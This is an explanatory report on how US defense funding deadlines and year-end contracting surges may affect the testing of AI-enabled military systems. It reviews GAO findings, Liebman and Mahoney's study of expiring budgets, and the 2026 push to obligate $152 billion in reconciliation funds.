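# Defense spending deadlines and the testing of military AI systems

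## How defense money expires and how new systems are tested

The United States Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, buys its weapons, equipment and software with money that Congress grants for a limited time. Officials must commit the money by a fixed date, usually by signing a contract, and can't use it for anything new after that. This leads to a surge of contracts in September, the last month of the federal fiscal year. The department now faces these deadlines as it buys drones and other AI-enabled systems in large numbers, partly with a one-time grant of about $152 billion from July 2025.

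An AI-enabled system has at least one function that depends on a machine-learning model, a program that learns its task from example data. Such a model can do well on the data its makers tried and then fail in fog, or on a vehicle under camouflage netting. Finding these failures before troops rely on the system takes time, trained people and access to the model, and a buyer in a hurry may not arrange for enough of each. Whether spending deadlines lead to insufficient testing is an empirical question. It involves both the spending process and the testing process, which different officials run under different rules.

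### Appropriation, obligation and payment

An appropriation is a provision of law that gives an agency authority to commit money and pay it out of the Treasury (Aherne, *Appropriations Duration of Availability*, 2024). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines an obligation in *Defense Budget* (2026) as "a definite commitment that creates a legal liability of the government". An agency creates an obligation when it signs a contract or places an order. It pays later, sometimes years later, as the contractor does the work.

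The legal deadline applies to the obligation. Money for operations, which covers training, maintenance and daily running, can typically be obligated for one fiscal year, from October 1 to September 30. Research and development money, which also pays for testing, lasts two years, and procurement money lasts three. Shipbuilding is the main exception, with five years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023), which prepares analysis for Congress. The department can obligate the July 2025 grant until September 30, 2029, which is longer than procurement money usually lasts, and Congressional Research Service analysts put the last date for payments at the end of fiscal 2034.

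Once the period ends, the money expires. Officials cannot sign new contracts with it, but they can generally keep paying bills on old ones for five more years, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on Balances Carried Forward by the DoD*. The Treasury then cancels what is left. The department loses money this way even though it tries hard to spend it. The Heritage Foundation (2021), a conservative think tank, cites a GAO total of $127.6 billion in canceled defense funds between fiscal 2009 and 2019, with operations accounts losing the most.

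Research and procurement programs often face pressure to obligate money well before the legal deadline. Department benchmarks listed by GAO call for programs to obligate 90 percent of research money and 80 percent of procurement money in the first year, though the law allows two years for research and three for procurement. Officials from one Marine Corps vehicle program told GAO that missing a benchmark can bring extra oversight and a smaller budget. A separate rule limits a late rush by barring the department from obligating more than 20 percent of its appropriated money in the last two months of the fiscal year, when an even pace would use about 17 percent.

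Sequestration, an automatic percentage cut to certain government funds, creates another kind of spending deadline. Unlike expiry, which takes away all the money officials have not committed, it takes a set share. Where the cut falls on money not yet obligated, officials have a reason to sign contracts before it takes effect, even if the money would otherwise have remained available for years.

### What a late budget does to the calendar

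The fiscal year starts on October 1, usually before Congress has passed a budget. The Defense Department operated under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps funding near earlier levels, in 37 of the 49 fiscal years that GAO counted. These laws generally forbid new programs, and since fiscal 2010 each one has also barred the department from using the stopgap money to start production of new items or raise production rates. New purchases therefore have to wait for the full-year spending law, which leaves less time to sign contracts.

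Fiscal 2026 opened with a 42-day lapse in funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). A stopgap followed on November 12, with the usual ban on new research programs, and then a second lapse lasted a few days. Congress passed the full-year law on February 3, 2026. This left a new research program a little under eight months, instead of twelve, to meet its first-year benchmark, and almost twenty months before its money expired. In the meantime, the department could draw on the $382.4 billion in unobligated older funds it had entered the year with, but only for the purposes Congress had already set.

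Fiscal 2027 has begun the same way, with a stopgap through December 11 (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). The Space Force had to put its new programs on hold until then (Williams, 2026, *Space Force braces for stalled progress amid lack of full funding*). On December 3, a full-year defense budget was still unsettled (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The White House has reportedly suggested another extension, to March 31 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*), which would leave new programs half the fiscal year.

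GAO compared fiscal years between 2013 and 2023 that had stopgaps of three months or less with those that had longer ones. In the years with shorter stopgaps, 41 percent of the money in research accounts had been committed by the end of March, compared with 31 percent in the years with longer ones. The share left to the final quarter was higher in the years with longer stopgaps, at 27 percent rather than 20 for research and 25 percent rather than 20 for procurement. Operations accounts barely differed between the two groups.

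This comparison covers only nine fiscal years, but the accounts that bunched up in September had money with at least another year to run, so expiry cannot explain the bunching. The first-year benchmarks may explain it, and so may late funding, since a program that gets its money in February signs contracts later than one that gets it in October. Contracting officers feel the crowding either way, and military officials told GAO that the capacity of contracting offices becomes a bottleneck. The effect is far from universal, though. Of 74 programs in a GAO survey, which was not a representative sample, 36 reported delays or other schedule effects from stopgap funding and 33 reported little or no effect of any kind.

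### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing the system. Testers look for faults and check the system against its specifications. For example, they check whether a drone flies as far as the contract requires and how often its model mistakes a tractor for a tank. The contractor and the military program office that manages the purchase do much of this work. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees it for selected programs.

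Operational testing determines whether a system works for its mission when its intended users operate it. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs these tests, requires trained operators to use a version that represents what the factory will produce or what troops will receive. Conditions must be realistic, including the weather, threats and supporting equipment the operators would meet in service. Each military service has an operational test agency, separate from the program office, that plans and runs the tests. The department's companion manual, *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Some of these systems are weapons that also fall under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

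The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sits above the test agencies. Congress created it in 1983, and the department cut it back in 2025. DOT&E oversees only the systems it selects, reviewing their test plans and reporting independently on the results. For covered systems, it also approves the plans for live-fire tests, which DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* describes as a check on how vulnerable a system and its users are to attack. GAO audits programs and policies from outside the department but runs no tests. It recommends changes, which the department may decline.

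The instruction ties testing to money by requiring that planning for operational tests start alongside the acquisition strategy, the plan for how to buy the system, so that testers can influence the contract. Test planning must also allow time to correct faults and check the corrections. Practice may well lag behind these requirements. A year after the instruction took effect, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the department's policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked good commercial practices, including involving testers early. GAO recommended that policy require testers' input into acquisition strategies. The department agreed, and in March 2026 it expected to finish revising its acquisition policies by January 2028.

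### The routes a purchase can take

The major program is the traditional acquisition route for a ship, an aircraft or a large missile, and it requires a formal review before each phase. The middle tier of acquisition is a faster route, with fewer formal reviews, for prototyping or fielding a system within about five years. A software route covers code that developers release in frequent updates, and an urgent route covers commanders' needs that cannot wait for the normal process. The 2024 instruction on operational testing applies to all of these routes, so a program on a fast route still has to test, even though it has less time and fewer points at which a senior official can stop it.

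The route is separate from the legal form of the deal. Officials can use an ordinary procurement contract or, for many prototypes, an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most procurement rules. These agreements are popular with technology companies that have never sold to the government. They leave more to negotiation, so testers' rights to data and access depend more on what the two sides write into the agreement. Either form obligates money on the day it is signed.

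### One purchase from appropriation to use

Suppose the Army wants a small reconnaissance drone whose onboard model picks out vehicles in the video and alerts the operator. The program is invented, but the rules and the date of the 2026 budget law are real. Congress provides $30 million in research money for prototypes, then production money two years later.

| Date | Step | Money | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
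| February 2026 | Congress passes the budget | Army may obligate $30 million until September 30, 2027 | Testers contribute to the acquisition strategy |
| August 2026 | Army signs the prototype contract | Army obligates $27 million, the 90 percent benchmark | Contract sets the number of test drones and the testers' access to data |
| Fall 2026 to late 2027 | Company builds and revises prototypes | Army pays as work arrives | Developmental testing: the model on unfamiliar video, then flights on a range |
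| March 2028 | Army orders a first production batch | Army obligates fiscal 2028 procurement money, open until September 30, 2030 | Some of the batch goes to the testers |
| Fall 2028 | Soldiers fly the drones in a field trial | Research money pays for the trial | Operational testing |
| Spring 2029 | Army orders the rest and issues drones to units | Army obligates more procurement money | Further tests whenever the company changes the model |

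The Army signs its first contract more than two years before any unit depends on the drone. If it had signed on the last night of September 2026 instead of in August, every test in the table could still have taken place on schedule. Signing early or in a rush does not by itself mean that anyone receives an untested system.

If the Army's contracting office has three weeks instead of the three months it wanted, it may copy the terms of an older contract that covered airframes and had no terms for AI models. The testers may then find in 2027 that they have only two of the ten drones they need, or that the company doesn't have to show them how the model performed in its own trials. They can ask for more, but that requires a new negotiation and new money, and by then most of the research money is committed.

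The March 2028 order shows a different problem. Operational testers need drones that represent the production version, so the Army has to buy some before it knows whether they work in the field. But the Congressional Research Service explains that Congress generally provides the whole cost of such items in a single year's budget, so an office under pressure to meet the 80 percent benchmark could be tempted to order most of the fleet at once. If a bad test result then came back in the fall, the money would already be committed, and officials could in practice only repair the drones or accept them as they are.

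### Two kinds of deadline

All of this concerns spending deadlines, the dates by which officials must obligate money or see it lost or cut. They affect the weeks before officials sign a contract. A fielding deadline is the date by which troops must have a system, and it affects the months before delivery, when testing takes place. If the Army had promised the hypothetical drone to a unit by June 2028, the field trial that fall would come too late. The Army would have to shorten the trial, issue the drones without it or break the promise, even if its money never expired.

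The distinction is easy to miss because both dates make people rush and a late budget can connect them. If Congress had passed the 2026 law on time, in October 2025, the Army might have signed its prototype contract about four months sooner. Because the delivery date is fixed in June 2028, the delay would take those four months from building and testing. In that case, the stopgap causes the loss by delaying the signature, and rushing to sign once the money arrives would give testers some of the time back.

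The worry about spending deadlines depends on a chain of causes. A deadline leaves officials too little time to prepare, which results in a poor contract. The poor contract leads to less thorough testing, which misses faults that later show up in use. Any of these links may fail. An office that prepared during stopgap funding can sign a sound contract within days of getting its money, testers can sometimes obtain through a later amendment what the first contract left out, and a drone that nobody tested properly may still work. Almost no study has followed purchases along the whole chain, and most of the evidence concerns only one link.

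## Theory and statistics on contracts signed before a deadline

Federal auditors have criticized September purchases since at least the 1970s. GAO (1979) summarized its earlier reviews of several agencies, including the Army, and concluded that officials sometimes obligated money at the end of the year only to keep it from lapsing. GAO questioned whether the government needed some of the supplies, and whether prices that officials had negotiated in a hurry and without competition were fair.

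*"Hurry-up" Spending* (1980), by the Senate Subcommittee on Oversight of Government Management, followed hearings on the same problem. The senators found too little competition, low-priority purchases, weak negotiation and poorly defined statements of work. The last of these is the most likely to affect testing, because a statement of work sets out what the supplier must deliver, including anything the testers will need.

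GAO's *Government Agencies Need Effective Planning To Curb Unnecessary Year-End Spending* (1980), based on a close review of four civilian agencies, describes the shortcuts that contracting staff took. They skipped the usual survey of a supplier before an award, left out the analysis of costs and prices, or added work to an existing contract instead of holding a competition. They also signed some contracts too early and negotiated the price afterwards. But GAO considered some September spending sensible, for example when a long negotiation happened to finish then. Faults in year-end files also do not show by themselves that the deadline caused them, since contracts signed in February may have had the same faults.

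Eighteen years later, GAO was more optimistic in *Year-End Spending* (1998). GAO reported that procurement reforms had addressed most of the Senate's complaints, Congress was making more money available for longer than a year, and agencies had less to spare for low-priority purchases. Officials at the White House budget office and nine inspectors general told GAO that the year-end rush was easing, according to Route Fifty's *GAO* (1998), a press report on the review. GAO could not check this because the agencies' quarterly spending figures were unreliable.

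In 2012, Robert Hale, the Pentagon's comptroller, and Frank Kendall, its head of acquisition, warned in a memo that the department risked encouraging "quick but poor business deals", according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). They promised that managers who released money for higher priorities would not automatically get less the next year.

### How a careful agency ends up in a rush

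*Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) explains the September rush without assuming that officials are careless. A 2013 working paper by Liebman and Mahoney with the same title presents the simplest form of the model, which divides the year into two halves. An agency gets a fixed budget on the first day of the year, loses whatever it has not spent by the last, and cannot borrow from the next year.

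The agency also does not know how much it will need. A flu outbreak or a change in military strategy can make spending in the second half far more valuable than anyone expected in the first. Within each half, every extra dollar does less good than the one before it, because the agency funds its best projects first and its contracting staff have less time for each deal when there are more of them.

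An imaginary Air Force base has $3 million for repairs and equipment, and every project costs $1 million. In the first half of the year, the commander can repair a roof, which is worth $3 million to the public. The commander can also buy generators, worth $1.5 million to the public, through a supplier's offer that ends in March. The second half is hurricane season, with an even chance of a storm. A storm would create two urgent repairs, worth $5 million and $3 million. Without one, the best remaining projects are repaving a road, worth $2 million, and replacing the office furniture, worth $0.6 million.

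| Plan for the first half | Value of the year's projects with a storm | Value without a storm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mend the roof, buy the generators, keep $1 million | $9.5 million | $6.5 million | $8.0 million |
| Mend the roof only, keep $2 million | $11.0 million | $5.6 million | $8.3 million |

Keeping $2 million is better on average, so a sensible commander passes up the generators. If no storm comes, the base still has $2 million in September. The commander repaves the road and then buys the furniture, which costs $1 million and is worth $0.6 million. Buying it is still the right choice for the base, which would otherwise lose the money. The public would have been $0.4 million better off if that $1 million had gone back to the Treasury.

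The example has both of the patterns that Liebman and Mahoney prove for the general case. Spending rises from $1 million in the first half of the year to $2 million in the second, and the value of each dollar falls from $3 to an average of $2.65. But value in the second half varies widely. In a year with a storm, it is $4 per dollar, so a late purchase can be worth more than an early one.

In the model, α is how valuable spending is in a given half, x is the amount the agency spends, and v is a function that rises by less with each extra dollar. The agency sees α₁, then chooses x₁ to maximize α₁v(x₁) + E[α₂v(x₂)], where E is the average over the possible values of α₂. Total spending, x₁ + x₂, cannot exceed the budget. Spending is wasteful when the value of the last dollar, αv′(x), is less than λ, the cost to society of providing that dollar. The agency ignores λ because it gets nothing for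 returning money.

Many officials also fear that Congress will cut next year's budget if they leave money unspent. Senator William Cohen complained in 1980 that managers who plan well and return money face "the prospect of having their budgets slashed", according to the Congressional Research Service. This fear adds to the pressure to spend, but in the model, the expiry date and uncertainty about the year are enough to create that pressure.

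In a 2010 draft, Liebman and Mahoney distinguished two reasons why purchases late in the year might be worse. Agencies may leave their least valuable projects until they know they have money to spare, or contracting staff may have so many contracts to close that they handle each one badly. In 2007, a federal advisory panel on acquisition blamed the second problem, linking the volume of late-year contracting to a lack of competition.

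Spending before a deadline can go wrong because the purchase is a low priority or because the staff writing the contract are overworked, and the difference matters a great deal for testing. A base can waste money on furniture under a perfectly good contract. A contract that gives testers too little to work with is more likely to result from overworked staff than from low priorities.

### Delayed purchases

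A September surge in contracts may reflect good purchases made a few months late rather than waste. Congress usually passes the budget late, so agencies may be signing contracts in September that they wanted to sign in May. Liebman and Mahoney also considered the possibility that officials put off whatever can wait, such as maintenance, until they know what the urgent work has cost.

| | Agencies save a buffer and then spend it | Agencies sign good contracts late |
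|---|---|---|
| Surge when Congress passes the budget on time | Yes | No, if late budgets are the cause |
| Quality of year-end projects | Lower on average | About the same |
| Effect of letting agencies keep unspent money | Smaller surge, better projects | Smaller surge, same quality |

Both accounts could be partly true, and the best way to tell them apart is to look at the quality of year-end projects. Even if the second is right, it is less reassuring about testing than about value for money. A drone that the Army badly needs is a good purchase whenever the contract is signed, but an office that has to sign a year's worth of such contracts in two months may still write them poorly.

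### The size of the September surge

Liebman and Mahoney measured the surge using the federal government's public database of contracts, which leaves out classified ones. Their data covered 14.6 million contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The Defense Department accounted for about 70 percent of that spending.

Agencies committed 8.7 percent of the year's contract money in the last week of September, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. They committed 16.5 percent in all of September, about twice an even monthly share. Every major agency had a surge, with at least 3.6 percent of its spending in the last week, compared with 1.9 percent at an even pace. A former contracting officer on the West Coast said he used to get a call at 9 p.m. every September 30, just after the fiscal year had ended in the East, asking whether he could use some money in the three hours he had left.

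The surge was largest for construction, office furniture and computing, where agencies can choose when to buy and can nearly always point to a need. It was very small for fuel, because the law forbids an agency to use this year's money for next year's routine supplies. It was also very small for military weapons systems, which Liebman and Mahoney attribute to long planning and to money that lasts more than a year.

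Late budgets add to the surge but explain only a little of it. In the appendix to their 2017 article, Liebman and Mahoney compared fiscal years 2000 to 2009, when budgets were about ten weeks late on average. A ten-week delay was associated with an increase of about 1 percentage point in the share of annual spending that fell in September, the last month of the fiscal year. That share was typically about 15 percent. For defense alone, the increase was 0.9 points. Without the delay, September would therefore still have about 14 percent of the year's spending, compared with about 8 percent if spending were even.

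The defense figure comes from only ten yearly observations, some from years with poorer data. GAO's comparison of shorter and longer stopgaps pointed to a larger effect on military research accounts, 7 points for the final quarter. A late budget may well matter more to a research program that Congress bars from starting under a stopgap than to an agency buying office furniture.

### How the computer projects scored

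Liebman and Mahoney used the IT Dashboard, a government website that tracks major federal computer projects, to test whether late purchases were worse. They downloaded the data in March 2010 and kept 686 projects with a combined planned cost of $130 billion. They classed a project as year-end if the agency signed the project's first contract in the last seven days of September. About 14 percent of the projects began in that week.

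Each project has an overall rating from 0 to 10, based on three scores. The cost score is 10 for a project within 5 percent of its planned cost and falls as spending departs further from the plan. The schedule score is 10 for a project up to 30 days late on average, 5 for one up to 90 days late, and 0 beyond that. The agency's chief information officer, who is in charge of its computing, gives the third score, rating from 1 to 5 how likely the project is to accomplish its goals. The officer considers whether the requirements are clear, whether the agency is watching the contractor closely and whether the project has qualified staff.

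The website converts the officer's score to the same ten-point scale and averages the three scores. If the officer's score is below the average, it becomes the overall rating. So a project that is exactly on time and on budget but gets a 2 out of 5 from the officer is rated 2.5 rather than 7.5. The procedure does not require anyone to test the system.

*Use it or lose it* (2017), a summary of the published article by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association, reports that last-week projects had at least 2.3 times the odds of a lower rating. If an ordinary project has a 20 percent chance of a poor rating, multiplying its odds by 2.3 raises that chance to about 37 percent, not 46, because odds are different from probabilities. The summary also reports that 26 percent of last-week projects received one of the two lowest ratings, compared with 3 percent of projects from the rest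 of the year.

The 2013 working paper gives a wider range, with the odds of a lower rating 2.2 to 5.6 times as high, depending on which other differences between projects the authors allowed for. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the paper, rounded this to "between two and six times more likely" in *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules* (2014). The shares of poorly rated spending are also higher in the working paper, at 49 percent for the last week and 9 percent for the rest of the year. The two versions may not group the ratings in the same way, so the published figures are safer to use.

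A few large projects account for much of the drop. Last-week projects scored about 1 point lower on the ten-point scale when projects were weighted by cost, and about half a point lower when all projects counted equally. Even the smaller gap was unlikely to be due to chance alone. In the working paper, counting projects equally, 10.6 percent of last-week projects fell below the middle rating, compared with 5.7 percent in the rest of the year.

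The whole drop comes from the chief information officers' scores. The odds that an officer gave a higher score to a last-week project were about one-seventh of the odds for other projects. The cost and schedule scores were about the same for both groups. Liebman and Mahoney note that these scores are less informative because agencies can reset a project's milestones after missing them. The officers are supposed to remember the misses. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the main evidence for a year-end drop in quality is the officers' opinions of how risky each project was.

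### Other reasons for the low scores

Officers might mark a project down because they remember its rushed start. An officer who arrived later should be less prone to this, so Liebman and Mahoney split the projects by how long the officer had been at the agency. They found lower ratings for last-week projects in both groups and concluded that the officers' memories were probably not the cause.

The published figures make that conclusion less certain than it sounds. The odds of a higher rating were 0.08 times those of other projects among officers with more than three years at the agency, and 0.30 times among newer officers. The drop was larger among the officers who were more likely to have seen the rush, as one would expect if memory affected the ratings. Both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be chance, but they do not rule out an effect of memory.

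Procrastination is another possible explanation. If the weakest contracting offices are also the slowest, their bad contracts will be concentrated in September, and giving them more time would not help. But among the 275 projects whose contracting office could be identified, late projects scored 0.82 points lower than early ones from the same office when each project counted equally, so weak offices do not seem to be the main cause. When projects were weighted by cost, the gap was 0.66 points, but the margin of error was too wide to distinguish it from zero.

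The Dashboard also listed only active projects. It included 94 percent of the major projects that began in 2008 but only 15 percent of those from 2004, because most of the older ones had been finished or canceled. Liebman and Mahoney argue that this makes the drop look smaller than it was, because agencies are likely to cancel the worst September projects and finish the best early ones ahead of time. They could not test this directly because the ratings did not exist when most of the missing projects were under way.

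Delay does not explain the low ratings well. If September projects were good purchases that could wait, they should have had normal ratings. The gap barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.99 points, when the comparison accounted for each project's phase and purpose, which suggests that it did not arise because agencies put off kinds of project that get low ratings in any month. But these categories are broad. "Information and technology management" covers 85 of the projects, which may differ greatly in urgency or difficulty.

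Together, the checks make it likely that last-week projects really had more problems, at least in the judgment of the officials responsible for them. Liebman and Mahoney acknowledge that the checks do not show whether the cause was low priority or haste.

### The Justice Department's carry-over fund

If expiring money causes the rush, an agency that can keep its unspent money should not have one. The Justice Department comes close to a natural test of this. Since 1992 it has been allowed to move unspent money, up to 4 percent of its annual revenue, into a fund that it can spend on computing and related projects for up to five years. It moved $1.8 billion into the fund between 1994 and 2006.

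| Share of annual contract spending in the last week, 2004–2009 | Computing | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 3.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Other agencies | 12.1 percent | 8.5 percent |

The Justice Department had an ordinary September rush in every category except computing, where it could keep unspent money. Other agencies rushed more on computing than on other purchases, while Justice rushed much less. Because Justice behaved differently with the two kinds of money, how well it manages contracts in general cannot easily explain the result. This is the clearest evidence that the deadline itself causes the surge.

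The evidence on quality is far weaker. Only one of the 15 Justice projects on the Dashboard began in the last week of September, and it had the highest rating. That fits the theory, but a single project can be good for many reasons, and Liebman and Mahoney warn against relying on this result.

The paper also uses its model to estimate what expiry costs. It fits the model to both the September surge and the fall in ratings, then lets the simulated agency keep its unspent money. The agency could then achieve the same value with a budget 13 percent smaller. This figure assumes that the officers' ratings are a fair measure of value and that Congress would not cut the next budget to take back the savings. It also leaves out a benefit of deadlines, which can force a slow agency to finish a purchase that would otherwise drag on.

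### A later study without a drop

Few researchers have looked for the same pattern in other data. In *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste*, published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Fichtner and Albanese (2018) returned to the Dashboard, using data for fiscal years 2014 to 2017 on 208 projects, 57 of which began in September. Mercatus researchers had earlier argued for changing the rules on expiring money, so Fichtner and Albanese had no obvious reason to play down the problem.

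Chief information officers gave the September projects a slightly higher average score, 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.90 for the rest. The difference was just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Cost and schedule had almost no relationship with the month of signing. The paper concluded that there was no obvious sign of lower quality.

Fichtner and Albanese used a simpler method than Liebman and Mahoney. They compared September with the other eleven months, which dilutes any effect of the last few days, and they did not adjust for differences between agencies or types of project. But these choices cannot account for all of the disagreement, because Liebman and Mahoney also found lower ratings for the whole last month, when the odds of a higher rating were 0.57 times the usual level before any adjustment. The treatment of large projects may explain more, since Liebman and Mahoney's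 estimate gives most weight to expensive projects, while Fichtner and Albanese counted each project equally.

Data quality is a problem for both studies. Fichtner and Albanese report that GAO checked 25 Defense Department computing programs in 2016 and found that the chief information officers had understated the risk in 19 of them. Errors on that scale could hide a real drop in quality. They also weaken the earlier finding of a drop, which depends on the same kind of scores. The cost data are worse. At least one entry differs from its planned cost by more than 86 million percent, which must be a mistake, and a correlation that includes such entries means very little.

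Fichtner and Albanese also examined about 32,000 contracts from the Energy and State departments for signs of weaker competition in September and found practically no difference. These records are also doubtful, since they include 383 State Department contracts with exactly 999 bidders each. Liebman and Mahoney did find a small difference in their much larger set of contracts.

Evidence from abroad is thin and mostly concerns other subjects. Fitzenberger, Furdas and Sajons (2016), for example, studied year-end spending on training programs for the unemployed. Canada allows agencies to carry over up to 5 percent of their budgets, yet in 2012 the minister in charge of spending still called for an end to "March Madness", the rush to spend before the fiscal year closes. This suggests that a small carryover allowance does not end the rush, though a politician's remark is weak evidence.

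### What is known about defense contracts

Liebman and Mahoney's quality sample includes only 46 defense projects, worth $14.9 billion. If they followed the general pattern, about six began in the last week of September, which is too few for a separate estimate. Liebman and Mahoney also left out one Defense Department project worth $45.5 billion, because it would have outweighed nearly everything else. It had an above-average rating and had not begun in the last week, so including it would probably have made the drop look larger.

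Defense counts for much more in the paper's figures on competition, because they cover all federal contracts, weighted by value, and the Defense Department signs most of those contracts. In the last week, the share of spending on contracts that were open to competition but drew only one bid rose by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of about 20 percent. In the paper's 2013 version, the increase is 1.7 points. The share of contracts that agencies awarded without any competition did not change.

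The share of cost-reimbursement contracts, in which the government pays the supplier's expenses as they arise, also fell, by about 3 percentage points. Officials often need extra approvals for such contracts, which may be hard to get in late September. Together with the single bids, this drop is a modest sign of haste. Both changes could affect testing, because a buyer with only one bidder has less power to insist on terms that help the testers, and a fixed price makes it harder to add test work later.

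Other evidence on defense is anecdotal. LegiStorm's *Yearend spending*, a listing of government reports, includes a March 1981 GAO letter to the defense secretary about a hurried year-end contract that cut corners and was overpriced. In 2007 Michael McPherson interviewed Defense Department contracting officers for a master's thesis and asked how they would measure the quality of year-end spending. He concluded that there was no practical way to measure it except in cases of flagrant abuse.

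The federal contract database records every later modification to a contract, so a researcher could check whether defense contracts signed in the last week of September need more changes or end up costing more than similar ones signed in the spring. Neither Liebman and Mahoney nor Fichtner and Albanese did this.

### From computer projects to AI-enabled weapons

These results may not apply to weapons, mainly because weapons money lasts longer. In Liebman and Mahoney's simulations, an agency with a two-year budget avoids 64 percent of the loss that expiry causes, and one with a three-year budget avoids 90 percent. The model implies that the Pentagon's two-year research money and three-year procurement money should involve much less waste than the annual budgets of civilian agencies. Weapons contracts show almost no September surge, which is consistent with this.

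The department's first-year benchmarks may undo part of the advantage, since they give programs something close to a one-year deadline for most of their money. A program that misses a benchmark does not lose the money immediately, so the pressure is probably weaker than when funds are about to expire, though no one has measured by how much.

AI-enabled systems may also resemble computer projects more than ships and missiles. Many consist largely of software, and an office can order a batch of small drones that a company already sells with far less preparation than a new aircraft needs. In Liebman and Mahoney's sample, the surge was strongest among projects under $100 million, which take less planning. Purchases of AI may well bunch up in September more than purchases of traditional weapons do, although the ratings give less reason to expect bad results from smaller projects.

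The harder problem is that chief information officers rate how well a project is run, usually long before anyone can judge how well the finished system works. They may mark a project down for vague requirements or weak oversight of the contractor, faults that would hurt testing too. To this extent, the drop in ratings supports the first part of the worry about spending deadlines, that a rush to sign leads to a poorer contract. But a reconnaissance drone project with clear requirements, careful oversight and a score of 5 could still produce a model that mistakes tractors for tanks in fog.

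## The 2026 rush to commit $152 billion

In Liebman and Mahoney's model, money that can be spent over several years causes much less waste than money that must be spent within one. The Pentagon had more than four years to obligate its $152 billion from the July 2025 budget law. It obligated nearly all of the money in the first fifteen months, and almost half in the last ten weeks of that period. The department wanted to avoid an automatic cut to any money left unobligated on October 1, 2026, but it had already planned to spend the whole fund quickly, and the money reached its program offices late.

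### From the law to the first contracts

Congress passed the law through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that annual spending laws generally need. An annual law sets an amount for each account, such as Navy shipbuilding. The 2025 law instead divided its defense money into 13 broad sections by purpose, which gave the Defense Department unusual freedom over how to use it, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026). Some sources put the fund at $156 billion because they include $3.9 billion for nuclear weapons work at the Energy Department. *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (Liang and Flatoff, 2026) lists that money separately.

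The armed services committees asked for a detailed spending plan by August 22, 2025. The department sent a classified first part, covering about $90 billion, in October (Bertuca 2025, *DOD sends Congress first ‘tranche’ of budget reconciliation spending plan*). Lawmakers received the full plan in February 2026.

The department originally asked for $113.3 billion of reconciliation money for fiscal 2026, according to its *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview*. In the February plan, it intended to use the full $152 billion that year. It wrote that it would speed up spending "if that can be done without sacrificing effectiveness" but explained little else about the change, according to Breaking Defense's *Reconciliation revealed*.

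Program offices could not sign contracts until the money reached them. In March 2026, Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said all but $1.3 billion had gone to the services and program managers. Asked about offices that were still waiting, he said money sometimes takes time "to trickle down" (Defense One's *Record-smashing $1.5-trillion spending proposal will fund only the ‘most essential things’* (2026)). Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, blamed the White House budget office for holding the money until March. Many offices therefore had about six months to sign contracts, although the law had seemed to allow four years.

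On April 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Wicker's committee that the department had put only $26 billion on contract, but that "the floodgates" were about to open (Breaking Defense's *Reconciliation ‘floodgates’ about to open after slow start for contracts, Hegseth says*). Later figures come from several sources and do not all measure the same thing.

| Date in 2026 | Amount committed so far | Where the figure comes from |
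|---|---|---|
| April 30 | $26 billion | Hegseth, counting money on contract |
| July 21 | At most $81 billion | Democratic senators, who said that more than $75 billion of $156 billion was left |
| September 30 | About $140 billion | A Senate aide, who said "some 90 percent" of $156 billion |
| October 28 | $148.5 billion | The department's closeout estimate |

The July and September figures appear in Roll Call's *DOD spent record fiscal 2026 funds at breakneck pace in final weeks* (2026), which estimated that the department had obligated about $60 billion since late July. The closeout estimate raises that to nearly $70 billion, or roughly $1 billion a day, including weekends. The average over the first ten months was less than $100 million a day. The department was also spending the largest regular budget in its history, so its contracting staff had two surges of work at once.

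### Why unobligated money shrank on October 1

This cut does not affect most defense money, which is "discretionary" because Congress provides it in annual spending laws. The sequestration now in force applies only to "mandatory" money, which comes from other laws and includes the reconciliation funds.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* (2026) traces the cut to a failed budget deal. In 2011, Congress set up a joint committee to find at least $1.5 trillion in savings and threatened automatic cuts if it failed. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) later called these cuts "a blunt and indiscriminate instrument" that was never supposed to take effect. The committee failed, the cuts began in 2013, and Congress has extended them ten times. The procedure for the cuts comes from the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit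 Control Act of 1985.

The 8.3 percent rate comes from the 2011 savings target, not from a judgment about how much taking longer over a weapons contract should cost. The 2011 law aimed to save $1.2 trillion over nine years. Budget officials subtracted 18 percent for lower interest on the national debt, divided the rest by nine and assigned half to defense, about $54.7 billion a year. They then split that amount between discretionary and mandatory defense spending in proportion to their size. In fiscal 2021, the mandatory part came to 8.3 percent of the money subject to the cut, and Congress later locked in that rate for fiscal 2022 through 2031.

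The 1985 law exempts civilian agencies' unobligated balances from earlier years but not defense balances, so a defense program that waits past October 1 to obligate its money loses 8.3 percent of what it has left, usually permanently. Officials must also apply the cut equally to every program, project and activity in an account, according to OMB (2026). The department therefore cannot protect a promising drone by taking more from a weaker program in the same account.

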